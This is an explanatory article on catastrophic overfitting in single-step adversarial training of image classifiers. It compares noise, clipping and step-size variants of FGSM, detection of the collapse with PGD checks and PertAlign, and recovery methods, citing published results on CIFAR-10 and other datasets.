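# Noise, clipping and step-size changes that prevent catastrophic overfitting in single-step adversarial training

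## What is catastrophic overfitting, and what can be changed in a single-step attack?

Adversarial examples are inputs with a small, deliberately chosen perturbation that makes a neural network misclassify them. In an image, the perturbation can be too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training is the most common defence. At every training step, an algorithm perturbs the images to raise the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its predictions are), and the network learns from these images instead of the clean ones.

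Single-step adversarial training saves computation by building each perturbation from one gradient computation. Partway through training, however, the network can lose nearly all its resistance to stronger attacks, often within a few hundred weight updates, while still resisting the single-step attack it was trained on. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is Better than Free* (2020). Many of the proposed remedies change only how the single step builds its perturbation, leaving the network and the loss as they are.

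### The min-max problem and its price

Most experiments on the subject use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest permitted change to any pixel value. Its usual setting on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or 8 levels on the 255-level brightness scale. Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ of L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ; θ) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

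Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its correct label, δ the perturbation and L the loss. The inner maximization finds the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Solving the inner maximization exactly is NP-hard (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*), so every practical method approximates it.

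Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in several small steps. It starts from a random point inside the budget, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves each pixel a small distance in the direction that raises the loss. It then sets any entry of δ outside the interval from −ε to ε to the nearest endpoint, which is called clipping or projection, and repeats from the new point. PGD can follow a curved loss because it recomputes the gradient after every step. Each step requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, and the steps have to run one after another.

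The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, takes one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇L(x)).

If the loss is linear within the budget, with gradient g, then L(x + δ) = L(x) + Σⱼ gⱼδⱼ. Each term of the sum is largest when δⱼ has the sign of gⱼ and the full size ε, so FGSM gives the exact worst perturbation and more steps would not improve it. This argument fails on a curved loss, because the gradient at the clean image no longer describes the loss at a distance ε from it. FGSM therefore depends on local linearity, meaning that the loss must be almost linear throughout the budget.

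*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) measures training compute by counting forward-backward passes per weight update. Standard training needs 1 pass, FGSM training needs 2 (one for the attack and one for the weights), and PGD-10, which takes ten attack steps, needs 11, or 5.5 times as many as FGSM. Timings from Wong and colleagues are consistent with these counts. Their PGD-7 training, at 8 passes per update, took 104.94 seconds per epoch (one run through the training set), while their 2-pass FGSM training took 25.36. That is a ratio of 4.1, close to the 4 expected from the pass counts. Drawing noise or clipping adds almost no compute. GradAlign, a regularizer that rewards similar gradients at nearby points, roughly triples the compute of FGSM training. It changes the loss rather than the perturbation, but methods that need less compute are usually compared against it.

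### The signature of the collapse

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under a stated attack, and clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly without one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked both FGSM and PGD attacks during an FGSM training run on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, using PreAct ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. For more than twenty epochs, the average loss under PGD exceeded the average loss under FGSM by at most 5%, so FGSM's single step was nearly as damaging as PGD's many. Around epoch 23, PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Such a network has about the same accuracy on clean images (86.41% in the FGSM runs of de Jorge and colleagues at the same budget), so the FGSM perturbation had almost stopped causing errors.

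Clean accuracy does not reliably reveal catastrophic overfitting. The FGSM model of Wong and colleagues finished with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD. The finest-grained measurement comes from *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), which saved the weights every 100 batches. Between the last checkpoint before the collapse and the next one, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The rise makes sense because, once the training attack has become harmless, the network is in effect training on clean images. At larger perturbation budgets, some collapsed models also lose much of their clean accuracy.

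In Pan's run, validation accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, and a rerun with checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the drop took 75 batches. Over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, the direction of the training attack drifted away from the PGD direction, and the cosine between them fell from 0.79 to 0.32. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) also examines a collapse batch by batch and reports a slower one, with about 250 batches between the first loss of robustness and zero robustness. The starting time also varies, from epoch 13 in their 200-epoch run to epochs 19 to 21 in three of Pan's runs.

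The word "overfitting" is a little misleading here, because it normally means that a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli define catastrophic overfitting as a sudden rise in accuracy under the weaker training attack and a sudden fall in accuracy under a stronger attack, on both training and test images, so the model has overfitted to the training attack. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term in the same sense in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, and judge that earlier work had not explained the phenomenon systematically.

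Catastrophic overfitting is also separate from robust overfitting, which affects PGD training as well. In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack declines gradually on the test set during training but stays higher on the training set. Preventing catastrophic overfitting does not prevent this gradual decline. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM with GradAlign lost a little test robustness when trained for more than 30 epochs, but did not collapse even after 200. De Jorge and colleagues also saw a decline without a collapse in long runs of N-FGSM, their variant with stronger starting noise.

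During catastrophic overfitting, the loss surface becomes strongly curved along the attack direction. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-Step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) connects this to training only on perturbations of maximum size and never on the shorter ones along the same line. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that, as a result, a step about 20% as long as the full FGSM step fooled the network more often after the collapse than the full step, which overshot the harmful region.

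Gradient alignment measures local linearity as the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. It is 1 for a perfectly linear loss and about 0 for unrelated gradients. In the run that collapsed at epoch 23, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw alignment drop from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. They produced the same collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, so it does not require depth. One of those filters had turned into an edge detector that amplified pixel noise, and when they set it to zero, alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find any such filter in deep networks.

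### Measuring robustness

The usual test is PGD-50-10, which runs 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points, with a step size of ε/4 (2/255 at the usual ε of 8/255). An image counts as robust only if all ten attempts fail. Many papers add AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of strong attacks that needs no tuning, so a badly chosen step size cannot make a defence look stronger than it is. De Jorge and colleagues tested FGSM, GradAlign and N-FGSM with AutoAttack and found the same pattern as with PGD-50-10.

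Testing with an attack gives only an upper limit on true robustness, because the attack may miss a perturbation that fools the network. For small networks, formal verification can show how loose that limit is by computing the exact robustness. Wong and colleagues did this for a network trained with random-start FGSM on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At a budget of 0.1 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1), the network scored 97.53% under PGD and 96.8% by verification, so PGD overestimated its robustness by less than one percentage point. Verification was too slow for the larger CIFAR-10 networks, so the evidence for those comes from attacks.

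Accuracy under the training attack is not evidence of robustness, because it rises when the model collapses. Adding a few steps to the attack does not necessarily fix this. In Pan's run, robust accuracy measured with a three-step PGD attack, using steps of 2/255, rose to 86% while the ten-step version was successfully attacking the model. This is called gradient masking. Harmful perturbations still exist within the budget, but a short attack that follows the local gradient no longer finds them.

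### One formula for the single-step attack

De Jorge and colleagues write most single-step methods in one general form:

δ = ψ( η + α · sign(∇L(x + η)) ).

The procedure reads from the inside outwards. Choose a starting offset η and add it to the image. Compute the gradient of the loss there, not at the clean image. Move every pixel by the step size α along the sign of its gradient entry, and then apply the function ψ, which either clips the total perturbation to the interval from −ε to ε or leaves it as it is. (Keeping the pixel values themselves in their valid range is a separate operation.)

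FGSM is the case with η = 0, α = ε and no clipping, so every pixel moves by exactly ε, up or down. RS-FGSM, the random-start version that Wong and colleagues advocated, draws each entry of η uniformly between −ε and ε and clips the result. They recommend α = 1.25ε, which is 10/255 at the usual budget of 8/255. For example, if a pixel's random start is +5 (in units of 1/255) and its gradient is positive, the step takes it to +15 and clipping brings it back to +8, which removes 7 of the step's 10 units. If the gradient is negative, the pixel ends at −5, inside the budget, and clipping does nothing. An earlier method, R+FGSM, needs no clipping because its noise moves each pixel by ε − α and its step by α, which together cannot exceed ε. PGD repeats the formula with a small α and uses each result as the next η.

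The formula leaves several things open to change:

- The noise η can be weaker or stronger. N-FGSM draws it from a range wider than the budget.
- The clipping ψ can stay or go. With clipping, strong noise uses up room that the gradient step would otherwise have.
- The starting point does not have to be random. A perturbation saved from earlier in training can take the place of η.
- The gradient entries need not all count. The sign function gives a pixel with a tiny, unreliable gradient the same step as a pixel with a large one, and a method can drop the small entries.
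- The step size α can be larger or smaller, and it can differ from image to image.

Some of these changes require more computation than others. By de Jorge and colleagues' count, N-FGSM still needs 2 passes per update, as does ZeroGrad, which sets the smallest gradient entries to zero. Kim and colleagues' method, which tries several step lengths on each image, needs about 3, and MultiGrad, which compares gradients from three random points, needs 4.

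### How far a random start goes

In the experiments of Wong and colleagues at ε = 8/255, adding a random start to FGSM training raised PGD accuracy from 0.00% to 44.01%, and a longer step of 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. They concluded that FGSM with random initialization was as effective as PGD training, although PGD-7 on a similarly accelerated schedule reached 50.69% in the same comparison. When they increased the FGSM step to 16/255, accuracy fell back to 0.00% even with the random start.

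Andriushchenko and Flammarion then varied the budget and found that RS-FGSM raises the largest budget that works on CIFAR-10 only from 6/255 to 9/255. De Jorge and colleagues found the same in runs averaged over three random seeds. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD-50-10, in per cent, for PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | ε = 6/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 10/255 | ε = 12/255 |
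|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.58 / 56.33 | 86.41 / 0.00 | 82.08 / 0.00 | 80.60 / 0.00 |
| RS-FGSM | 87.00 / 54.87 | 84.05 / 46.08 | 85.21 / 0.00 | 65.22 / 0.00 |
| PGD-10 | 84.79 / 58.85 | 80.71 / 51.33 | 76.13 / 45.02 | 71.24 / 39.93 |

At 10/255, RS-FGSM has the highest clean accuracy of the three methods, so it looks like the best if robustness is ignored. Stopping training just before the collapse saves part of the lost robustness, but RS-FGSM itself only raises the perturbation size at which collapse occurs. A second gradient step raises it further but doesn't eliminate the collapse. PGD-2 training kept 38.13% robust accuracy at 12/255 but averaged 9.60% at 16/255, with wide variation between seeds.

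The perturbation size above which training fails depends on the training recipe and the data. Training for 200 epochs with α = ε, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that FGSM failed above 5/255 and RS-FGSM above 8/255. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, de Jorge and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 71.28% for RS-FGSM at 4/255 and 0.11% at 6/255.

Results conflict on ImageNet, a much larger dataset. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw RS-FGSM collapse after three epochs at a perturbation budget of 6/255, while plain FGSM did not. De Jorge and colleagues saw the reverse at the same budget, with robust accuracy of 16.49% for RS-FGSM and 0.08% for FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their run over several seeds because it would have taken too much compute, so the difference could be due to the training recipe or to chance. The evidence that a random start delays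 collapse is strong on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but much weaker on ImageNet.

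## Is it enough to stop training when a stronger attack detects the collapse?

A random start delays catastrophic overfitting but does not rule it out, so single-step training still needs a way to detect it. The simplest is to attack the network with PGD from time to time and stop training when its PGD accuracy falls. This keeps a partly robust model, but usually stops before training is finished. Later methods therefore respond to the drop by changing the training temporarily and then continuing.

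### The PGD check

Wong and colleagues proposed the check, which works as follows:

1. At the end of an epoch, take one minibatch of training images (128 images in their experiments).
2. Attack these images with five steps of PGD from a single starting point.
3. Compare the network's accuracy on them with the values from earlier epochs.
4. If the accuracy has suddenly dropped, stop training and keep the weights from before the drop.

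The check can use training images, because a collapsed model has almost no PGD accuracy on them either. The sample can also be small. If the true accuracy is 40%, a batch of 128 images gives an estimate with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a fall to nearly zero would be far too large to attribute to chance. The number of attack steps matters more. Five were enough for Wong and colleagues, but in Pan's run, described above, accuracy against a three-step attack rose during the collapse.

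On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, FGSM from a zero start finished with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50-10 when training ran to the end, and with 38.86% when the check stopped it. For RS-FGSM with an oversized step of 16/255, stopping raised this accuracy from 0.00% to 40.38%. These are averages over three random seeds. Every step size above 11/255 ended at zero accuracy in these experiments without stopping, and stopping recovered some robustness.

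The models saved by early stopping still perform poorly. Their clean accuracy was 71.14% and 70.93%, while RS-FGSM with the recommended step of 10/255, which did not collapse, reached 83.81% clean accuracy and 46.06% under PGD. Early stopping usually trades some clean accuracy for robustness, but these models were both less accurate and less robust than the one that did not collapse.

The training times suggest that this is because the stopped FGSM runs missed most of the phase in which the learning rate falls. They took 7.89 minutes on average, against 12.37 minutes for the full 30 epochs, so they ended around epoch 19 if all epochs took equally long. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rises to a peak in this schedule and then falls steadily to zero at epoch 30. At epoch 19 it was still above half its peak. Networks usually gain much of their final accuracy as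 the learning rate falls.

Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) give more direct evidence for this explanation in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained RS-FGSM with 25 random seeds on a 100-epoch schedule that divides the learning rate by ten at epochs 50 and 75, and they stopped each run when it collapsed. No run got past epoch 70. The runs that collapsed before the first learning-rate cut were worse than ordinary 30-epoch RS-FGSM, and those that survived it were consistently better. The quality of a stopped model therefore depends heavily on when it collapses, which varied between seeds under identical settings. Checking for collapse more often wouldn't change this, since it only finds the last good weights a little more precisely.

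### Switching to PGD and carrying on

Li and colleagues also found that a network can recover from a collapse. They compared two 30-epoch RS-FGSM runs, one that collapsed around epoch 26 and one that looked healthy when evaluated once per epoch. When they measured accuracy every 10 batches over the last five epochs, they found that the second run had also collapsed but had recovered within a few batches. They concluded that a random start helps mainly by letting the network recover.

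To test this, they removed the random start and trained with plain FGSM. Whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images suddenly fell, they trained on PGD examples for a few batches. The network collapsed several times and recovered each time. On the same schedule, RS-FGSM without the PGD batches failed permanently after around 15,000 batches. With both the random start and the PGD batches, collapses were much rarer. This is good evidence that a few PGD batches can undo a fresh collapse. The broader claim, that successful RS-FGSM runs succeed *because* they recover, has weaker support, since it comes from close tracking of one successful run and one failed run.

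The quick recovery suggests that a freshly collapsed network differs from one that was never robust. Li and colleagues think it can regain robustness as soon as the training attack again finds a harmful direction. They also checked that the recovered network had not merely overfitted to PGD. Immediately after a recovery, it scored 39.41% under PGD-50-10, 41.05% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 38.68% under the fast adaptive boundary attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. These scores are lower than a finished model's because training was still under way.

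Their method, FastAdv+, automates the procedure. Every 20 batches, it measures PGD accuracy on a randomly drawn held-out batch. If accuracy has dropped by more than 10 percentage points since the previous check, it uses ten-step PGD for the next 20 batches; otherwise it uses RS-FGSM. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy is lower throughout, the threshold is 5 points. Because a collapse no longer ends the run, FastAdv+ can use the long schedule that suits PGD training.

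The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, averaged over five runs, for PreAct ResNet-18 and the much larger Wide-ResNet 34-10. Each accuracy cell lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-50-10, in per cent.

| Training method | PreAct ResNet-18 | Minutes | Wide-ResNet 34-10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM, 30 epochs | 83.41 / 46.14 | 12.35 | 85.21 / 46.36 | 82.32 |
| FastAdv+ | 83.54 / 48.43 | 28.32 | 86.52 / 51.01 | 143.17 |
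| FastAdvW | 83.18 / 53.09 | 40.73 | 85.91 / 55.13 | 237.87 |
| PGD | 83.43 / 51.74 | 166.45 | 85.27 / 54.10 | 998.27 |

FastAdv+ has 2.3 points higher robust accuracy than RS-FGSM on the smaller network and 4.7 points higher on the larger one, but is still about 3 points below PGD on both. Part of the gain presumably comes from the longer schedule. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, the gain almost disappears (20.05% against 19.96%), although training took 331 minutes instead of 195.

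FastAdvW uses FastAdv+ as a warm-up. It trains for 70 epochs with a smaller budget of 4/255, then switches permanently to PGD at 8/255 and reaches its best checkpoint fewer than ten epochs later. It beats full PGD training in about a quarter of the time. The smaller early budget explains a little of the gain. The same change of budget raised PGD training from 51.74% to 52.14%, but FastAdvW is still almost a point ahead. The second cut in the learning rate, at epoch 75, falls in the PGD phase, so FastAdvW uses the more reliable attack for the part of training that early-stopped models miss.

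### What the check costs, and how it can go wrong

An RS-FGSM update needs two forward-backward passes, so 20 updates need 40. Checking one batch of the same size with ten-step PGD every 20 updates adds about 10 passes, or 25%. Checking once per epoch adds about 1.3% on CIFAR-10, where an epoch has 391 batches of 128 images and needs 782 passes. The five-step check of Wong and colleagues adds half of that.

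The infrequent check is enough for stopping if the program saves the weights every epoch. FastAdv+ needs the frequent check because it must detect a collapse while a few PGD batches can still reverse it. Li and colleagues say an epoch of FastAdv+ takes no longer than one of RS-FGSM, which is hard to reconcile with the 25%. Their published times can't be used to check this because the two methods ran for different numbers of epochs.

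The 10-point threshold is also rather small for measurements on a single batch. If the true robust accuracy stays at 45% and each held-out batch contains 128 images, the difference between two consecutive measurements has a standard deviation of about 6 points. Chance alone would then produce a drop of more than 10 points in roughly one check out of twenty, or about one false alarm per epoch. A false alarm shouldn't hurt robustness, since the network only trains on stronger examples for 20 batches. But those batches need 220 passes instead of 40, so at this rate false alarms would add nearly as much computation as the checks themselves. Li and colleagues report no false-alarm count to compare with this estimate.

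The rule can also miss a collapse, because it compares each measurement only with the previous one. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli observed a collapse that took 250 batches. If that decline were spread evenly over a dozen checks, accuracy would fall by three or four points per check, which might never trigger the switch. Comparing each measurement with the best recent value would catch a slow decline. A larger held-out batch would reduce the false alarms, but each check would take proportionally more computation.

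### Can the collapse be seen earlier?

A PGD check detects lost robustness, so it can only react once some of the damage has happened. The loss surface starts to curve before that, and curvature may be cheaper to measure. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, propose a measure called PertAlign, the cosine similarity between the input gradient at the attack's starting point and the input gradient at its end point:

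PertAlign = cos( ∇L(x + η), ∇L(x + η + δ) ).

Here η is the random start and δ is the step that the attack adds to it. The attack already computes the first gradient. The backward pass that updates the weights can produce the second with little extra computation by continuing one layer further, to the pixels. PertAlign therefore needs no additional passes through the network.

Its link to curvature follows from a short calculation. Write g for the gradient at the start, v for the direction of the step (in practice the sign of g), α for its size and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. A small step changes the gradient from g to about g + αHv. The part of Hv parallel to g only lengthens or shortens the gradient. The perpendicular part, (Hv)⊥, turns it through an angle of about α‖(Hv)⊥‖/‖g‖. Since the cosine of a small angle φ is about 1 − φ²/2,

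1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖².

When the loss is linear, H is zero and PertAlign is 1. Doubling the curvature makes PertAlign fall four times as far below 1. A value of 0.98 means the gradient has turned by about 11 degrees between the two ends of the step.

The formula has two limits. It holds for small steps, while PertAlign falls close to zero in a collapse, which means that the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. At that point the formula explains why the measure responds to curvature but no longer estimates how much there is. PertAlign also misses curvature that shortens the gradient without turning it, even though such curvature can make a full-sized step overshoot the point of highest loss. (The SORA training method sets its step size from a related quantity that does take the gradient's length into account.)

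In a run of plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues saw PertAlign begin to fall around batch 3775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged around batch 3825. At 391 batches per epoch, that lead is about an eighth of an epoch.

They tracked four other signals in the same run:

- Gradient alignment, the quantity that GradAlign rewards, began to fall at the same time as PertAlign.
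- ELLE, a measure of how far the loss departs from a straight line between sampled points, also began to rise around batch 3775, but it peaked much later. It has no fixed range, so they had to take its logarithm and rescale it before they could see the change clearly.
- The share of abnormal adversarial examples, meaning attacked images with a *lower* loss than the clean originals, rose only after the two accuracies had parted.
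- The divergence between the network's predictions on clean and on attacked images was similarly late.

Teymourian and colleagues describe PertAlign as consistently earlier than other proposed measures. By their own account of this run, though, gradient alignment fell at the same time, and the evidence that PertAlign was earlier than ELLE is weak. PertAlign's clear advantage over these two is that it needs less computation, since both require extra passes through the network.

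The lead of 50 batches comes from that single run and from reading where the curves begin to bend. Teymourian and colleagues also plotted PertAlign for other datasets, networks and single-step methods, and it dropped together with PGD accuracy. In one of these runs, the network collapsed, recovered and then collapsed for good, and PertAlign fell and rose with it. These plots are decent evidence that PertAlign drops when a network collapses, but they give little indication of how early the warning usually comes.

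Teymourian and colleagues do not set a PertAlign threshold for raising an alarm or count how often such an alarm would be false. One threshold may not suit every dataset. In their SORA runs, PertAlign was lower on average on PathMNIST, a set of small images of human tissue, than on CIFAR-10, although SORA stayed robust on both. Even a correct alarm may not call for intervention, because networks recovered on their own from the brief collapses that Li and colleagues observed.

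Even a reliable warning would not help early stopping much, because the weights from 50 batches earlier are just as undertrained. It would be more useful for a method like FastAdv+. Teymourian and colleagues consider the repeated PGD evaluation the most time-consuming part of that method and suggest replacing it with PertAlign. By the count above, this would save about 10 of every 50 passes, or 20% of the training compute, but they did not report testing the combination. An earlier warning may also be possible. In Pan's run, the direction of the training attack drifted away from the PGD direction for 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, but measuring that drift requires running PGD.

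### Repairing a model after it has collapsed

Even if no warning catches the collapse in time, the collapsed weights may still be worth keeping. Zhao and colleagues tried to repair them with methods for removing backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger pattern that an attacker planted in the training data. They regard the FGSM perturbation in a collapsed model as a weak trigger of this kind. After a collapse, they trained the network on clean images for one epoch and then returned to single-step adversarial training. The clean epoch can break the network's dependence on the FGSM pattern, but the robustness has to come from the adversarial training that follows.

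They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 at ε = 16/255, twice the usual value, where RS-FGSM collapsed in all three runs. The table compares the final models produced with different fixes to the best checkpoint from RS-FGSM training, which a perfect stopping rule would have kept. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM, best checkpoint | 54.69 | 17.85 | 12.63 | 0 of 3 |
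| RS-FGSM, final | 80.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 of 3 |
| Fine-tune all layers | 73.79 | 21.75 | 15.11 | 3 of 3 |
| Fine-tune only the first layers | 78.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 of 3 |
| Reinitialize the first layers, freeze them, fine-tune the rest | 72.82 | 21.87 | 15.22 | 3 of 3 |
| Reinitialize the first layers, fine-tune all | 72.82 | 21.98 | 15.28 | 3 of 3 |

In the most direct comparison between stopping and continuing training, the successful repairs beat the best checkpoint by about 4 points under PGD and 18 to 19 points on clean images. The three successful variants performed almost identically, so reinitializing layers seems to add little to ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the first layers alone failed every time, which suggests that the later layers have to change too.

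How well some of the repairs work depends on the training method. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with FGSM-MEP, which starts its attack from accumulated earlier perturbations and adds a penalty to the loss. Fine-tuning all layers again kept all three runs stable and ended at 28.62% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 20.10% for the best checkpoint without repair. The variant that freezes the reinitialized layers was stable in only one of three runs.

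Zhao and colleagues warn that the recovery can be temporary and that collapse tends to return. That is plausible, because training goes back to the same single-step attack that caused the collapse. But the warning is hard to reconcile with their three stable runs out of three, unless some of those runs needed more than one round of fine-tuning. Anyone who uses this repair would therefore have to keep checking with PGD afterwards. A clean epoch takes 391 passes, compared with 220 for the 20 PGD batches of FastAdv+, so the repair takes more computation than catching the collapse early, though it still works when the early check has missed the collapse.

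## What happens when the starting noise is larger and the perturbation is not clipped?

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2022, is meant to prevent collapse, whereas stopping, switching and repairing deal with it after it has begun. It differs from RS-FGSM in using starting noise twice as wide as the perturbation budget and leaving the perturbation unclipped. In the 2022 experiments, N-FGSM stayed robust at budgets where RS-FGSM lost all robustness, and it matched GradAlign with about a third of the computation.

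### The attack, step by step

For every batch of training images, N-FGSM does the following:

1. Draw noise η for each pixel, uniformly between −k and k, with k = 2ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the noisy image x + η.
3. Move each pixel by α = ε along the sign of its gradient entry, so that δ = η + ε · sign(∇L(x + η)).
4. Update the weights on x + δ, without clipping δ back into the budget.

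At ε = 8/255, the noise can move a pixel by up to 16 levels, and the full perturbation can move it by up to 24, three times the budget. If the sign of the gradient does not depend on the noise, about half of the pixels end up outside the budget. The attacks later used to test the network still change each pixel by at most 8 levels.

Earlier single-step methods mostly kept training perturbations within the test budget. Larger perturbations never appear in the test, so training on them might reduce clean accuracy for no benefit. N-FGSM instead treats the noise as data augmentation. The noisy image counts as a new training image, much like a cropped or mirrored photograph, and the attack is centred on it. A step of size ε is then within the budget around the noisy image, so there is no reason to clip around the original.

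Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier had tried unclipped noise earlier, though only with k = ε, in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020). They combined it with a full FGSM step and called the method NFGSM. They argued that plain FGSM can reach only the corners of the budget, and that moving the centre of the attack gives the network more varied perturbations to learn from. They also warned that a perturbation outside the budget could change what a person sees in the image, so they used such perturbations only for training.

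Removing the clipping did not guarantee robustness, and testing with PGD alone did not reveal the problem. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, Schwinn and colleagues' NFGSM models averaged 64% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 4/255 but only 3% under SPSA. RS-FGSM models averaged 58% under PGD and 2% under SPSA. SPSA estimates the gradient from loss values at randomly shifted inputs, so it can still work when the network's own gradients are misleading. On CIFAR-10, however, NFGSM models kept 50% accuracy under the stronger of the two attacks. Schwinn and colleagues fixed the weakness on Fashion-MNIST with an extra first layer that adds learned noise to the input, which raised SPSA accuracy to 78%.

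### What clipping does to the gradient step

Suppose ε = 8, in levels of 1/255, and a pixel starts with noise of +13. If its gradient entry is positive, the step of +8 takes the perturbation to +21, and N-FGSM leaves it there. Clipping would reduce it to +8, but it would also reduce the noise alone to +8, so the step would have no effect. If the gradient entry is negative, the step takes the perturbation to +5. The clipped noise alone would be +8, so with clipping the step changes the pixel by 3 levels instead of 8.

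De Jorge and colleagues describe this as a reduction of the effective step size. For one pixel, it is the distance between the end point with the gradient step and the end point without it, after clipping both:

α_eff = | clip(η + α·s) − clip(η) |,

where s is the sign of the gradient entry, +1 or −1. Without clipping, α_eff is always α. With clipping, and again assuming that the sign does not depend on the noise, the average over uniform noise is

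mean α_eff = αε/k, for k ≥ ε + α.

Clipping removes more of the gradient step as the noise gets wider. With α = ε = 8, an average of 6 of the step's 8 levels remain at k = ε, 4 at k = 2ε and 2 at k = 4ε. The formula doesn't cover k = ε, so that value comes from averaging directly.

De Jorge and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with noise magnitudes from ε to 4ε, and clipped the perturbation to ε, 2ε or 3ε, or not at all. At every noise magnitude, looser clipping gave higher robust accuracy, and the harm from clipping grew with the noise. Clipping to ε also tended to lower the loss on perturbed images, which means that it weakened the attack.

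To isolate the effect of clipping, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli removed it while keeping k = α = ε. At 8/255, accuracy under PGD-50-10 rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, averaged over five seeds, while clean accuracy fell from 86.35% to 82.66%. The largest perturbation budget without collapse rose from 8/255 to 11/255. They chose each run's best checkpoint by its accuracy on test images, which slightly inflates all the figures but should hardly affect a difference of 4 points.

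A comparison of clipped and unclipped runs suggests that the effective step size explains most of this difference in robustness. Clipping reduces RS-FGSM's recommended step of 1.25ε to an average effective step of 0.86ε. In the experiments of de Jorge and colleagues, unclipped training with k = ε reached 44.44% robust accuracy with a step of 0.75ε and 48.16% with a step of ε. Linear interpolation between these results predicts 46.07% at 0.86ε, and RS-FGSM scored 46.08% in the same setup. Interpolation also predicts a clean accuracy of 83.5%, close to the measured 84.05%. The agreement must be partly luck, but it is consistent with clipping reducing robustness at this budget mainly by shortening the step.

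A longer step can't fully make up for what clipping removes. With RS-FGSM's noise, the average effective step reaches ε only when α = 2ε. But a step that long carries every pixel to or past the edge of the budget, whatever its starting noise, so clipping sets them all to exactly +ε or −ε and no noise remains in the final perturbation. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, RS-FGSM collapsed at this step size. Because N-FGSM doesn't clip the perturbation, it can take a full gradient step and still keep the noise.

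### How much noise, and how long a step?

The next table gives de Jorge and colleagues' results for unclipped training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with different noise magnitudes and step sizes. Each cell lists clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD-50-10, in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| Noise magnitude | α = 0.75ε | α = ε | α = 1.25ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5ε | 85.52 / 44.14 | 81.54 / 47.93 | 82.81 / 0.00 |
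| k = ε | 85.03 / 44.44 | 81.57 / 48.16 | 77.32 / 49.68 |
| k = 2ε | 84.49 / 44.44 | 80.58 / 48.12 | 76.49 / 49.77 |

As long as training does not collapse, robust accuracy depends almost entirely on the step size, and quadrupling the noise from 0.5ε to 2ε changes it by at most 0.3 points. At the usual step of α = ε, even the weakest noise in the table prevents collapse at this budget, whereas plain FGSM, which adds no noise, ends at 0.00% robust accuracy.

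Stronger noise allows a longer step before the network collapses. With k = 0.5ε, a step of 1.25ε causes collapse. With k = ε, the same step gives 49.68% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε reduces it to zero. A larger perturbation budget also needs stronger noise. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's unclipped training with k = ε failed above 11/255, while N-FGSM with k = 2ε still worked at 16/255. Their longer training schedule may account for some of that difference.

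N-FGSM also makes the perturbation larger, but size alone does not prevent the collapse. The average squared perturbation per pixel is k²/3 + α², which is 7ε²/3 with the default settings, compared with ε² for FGSM. When de Jorge and colleagues lengthened the FGSM step without adding noise, robust accuracy stayed at zero even for large steps.

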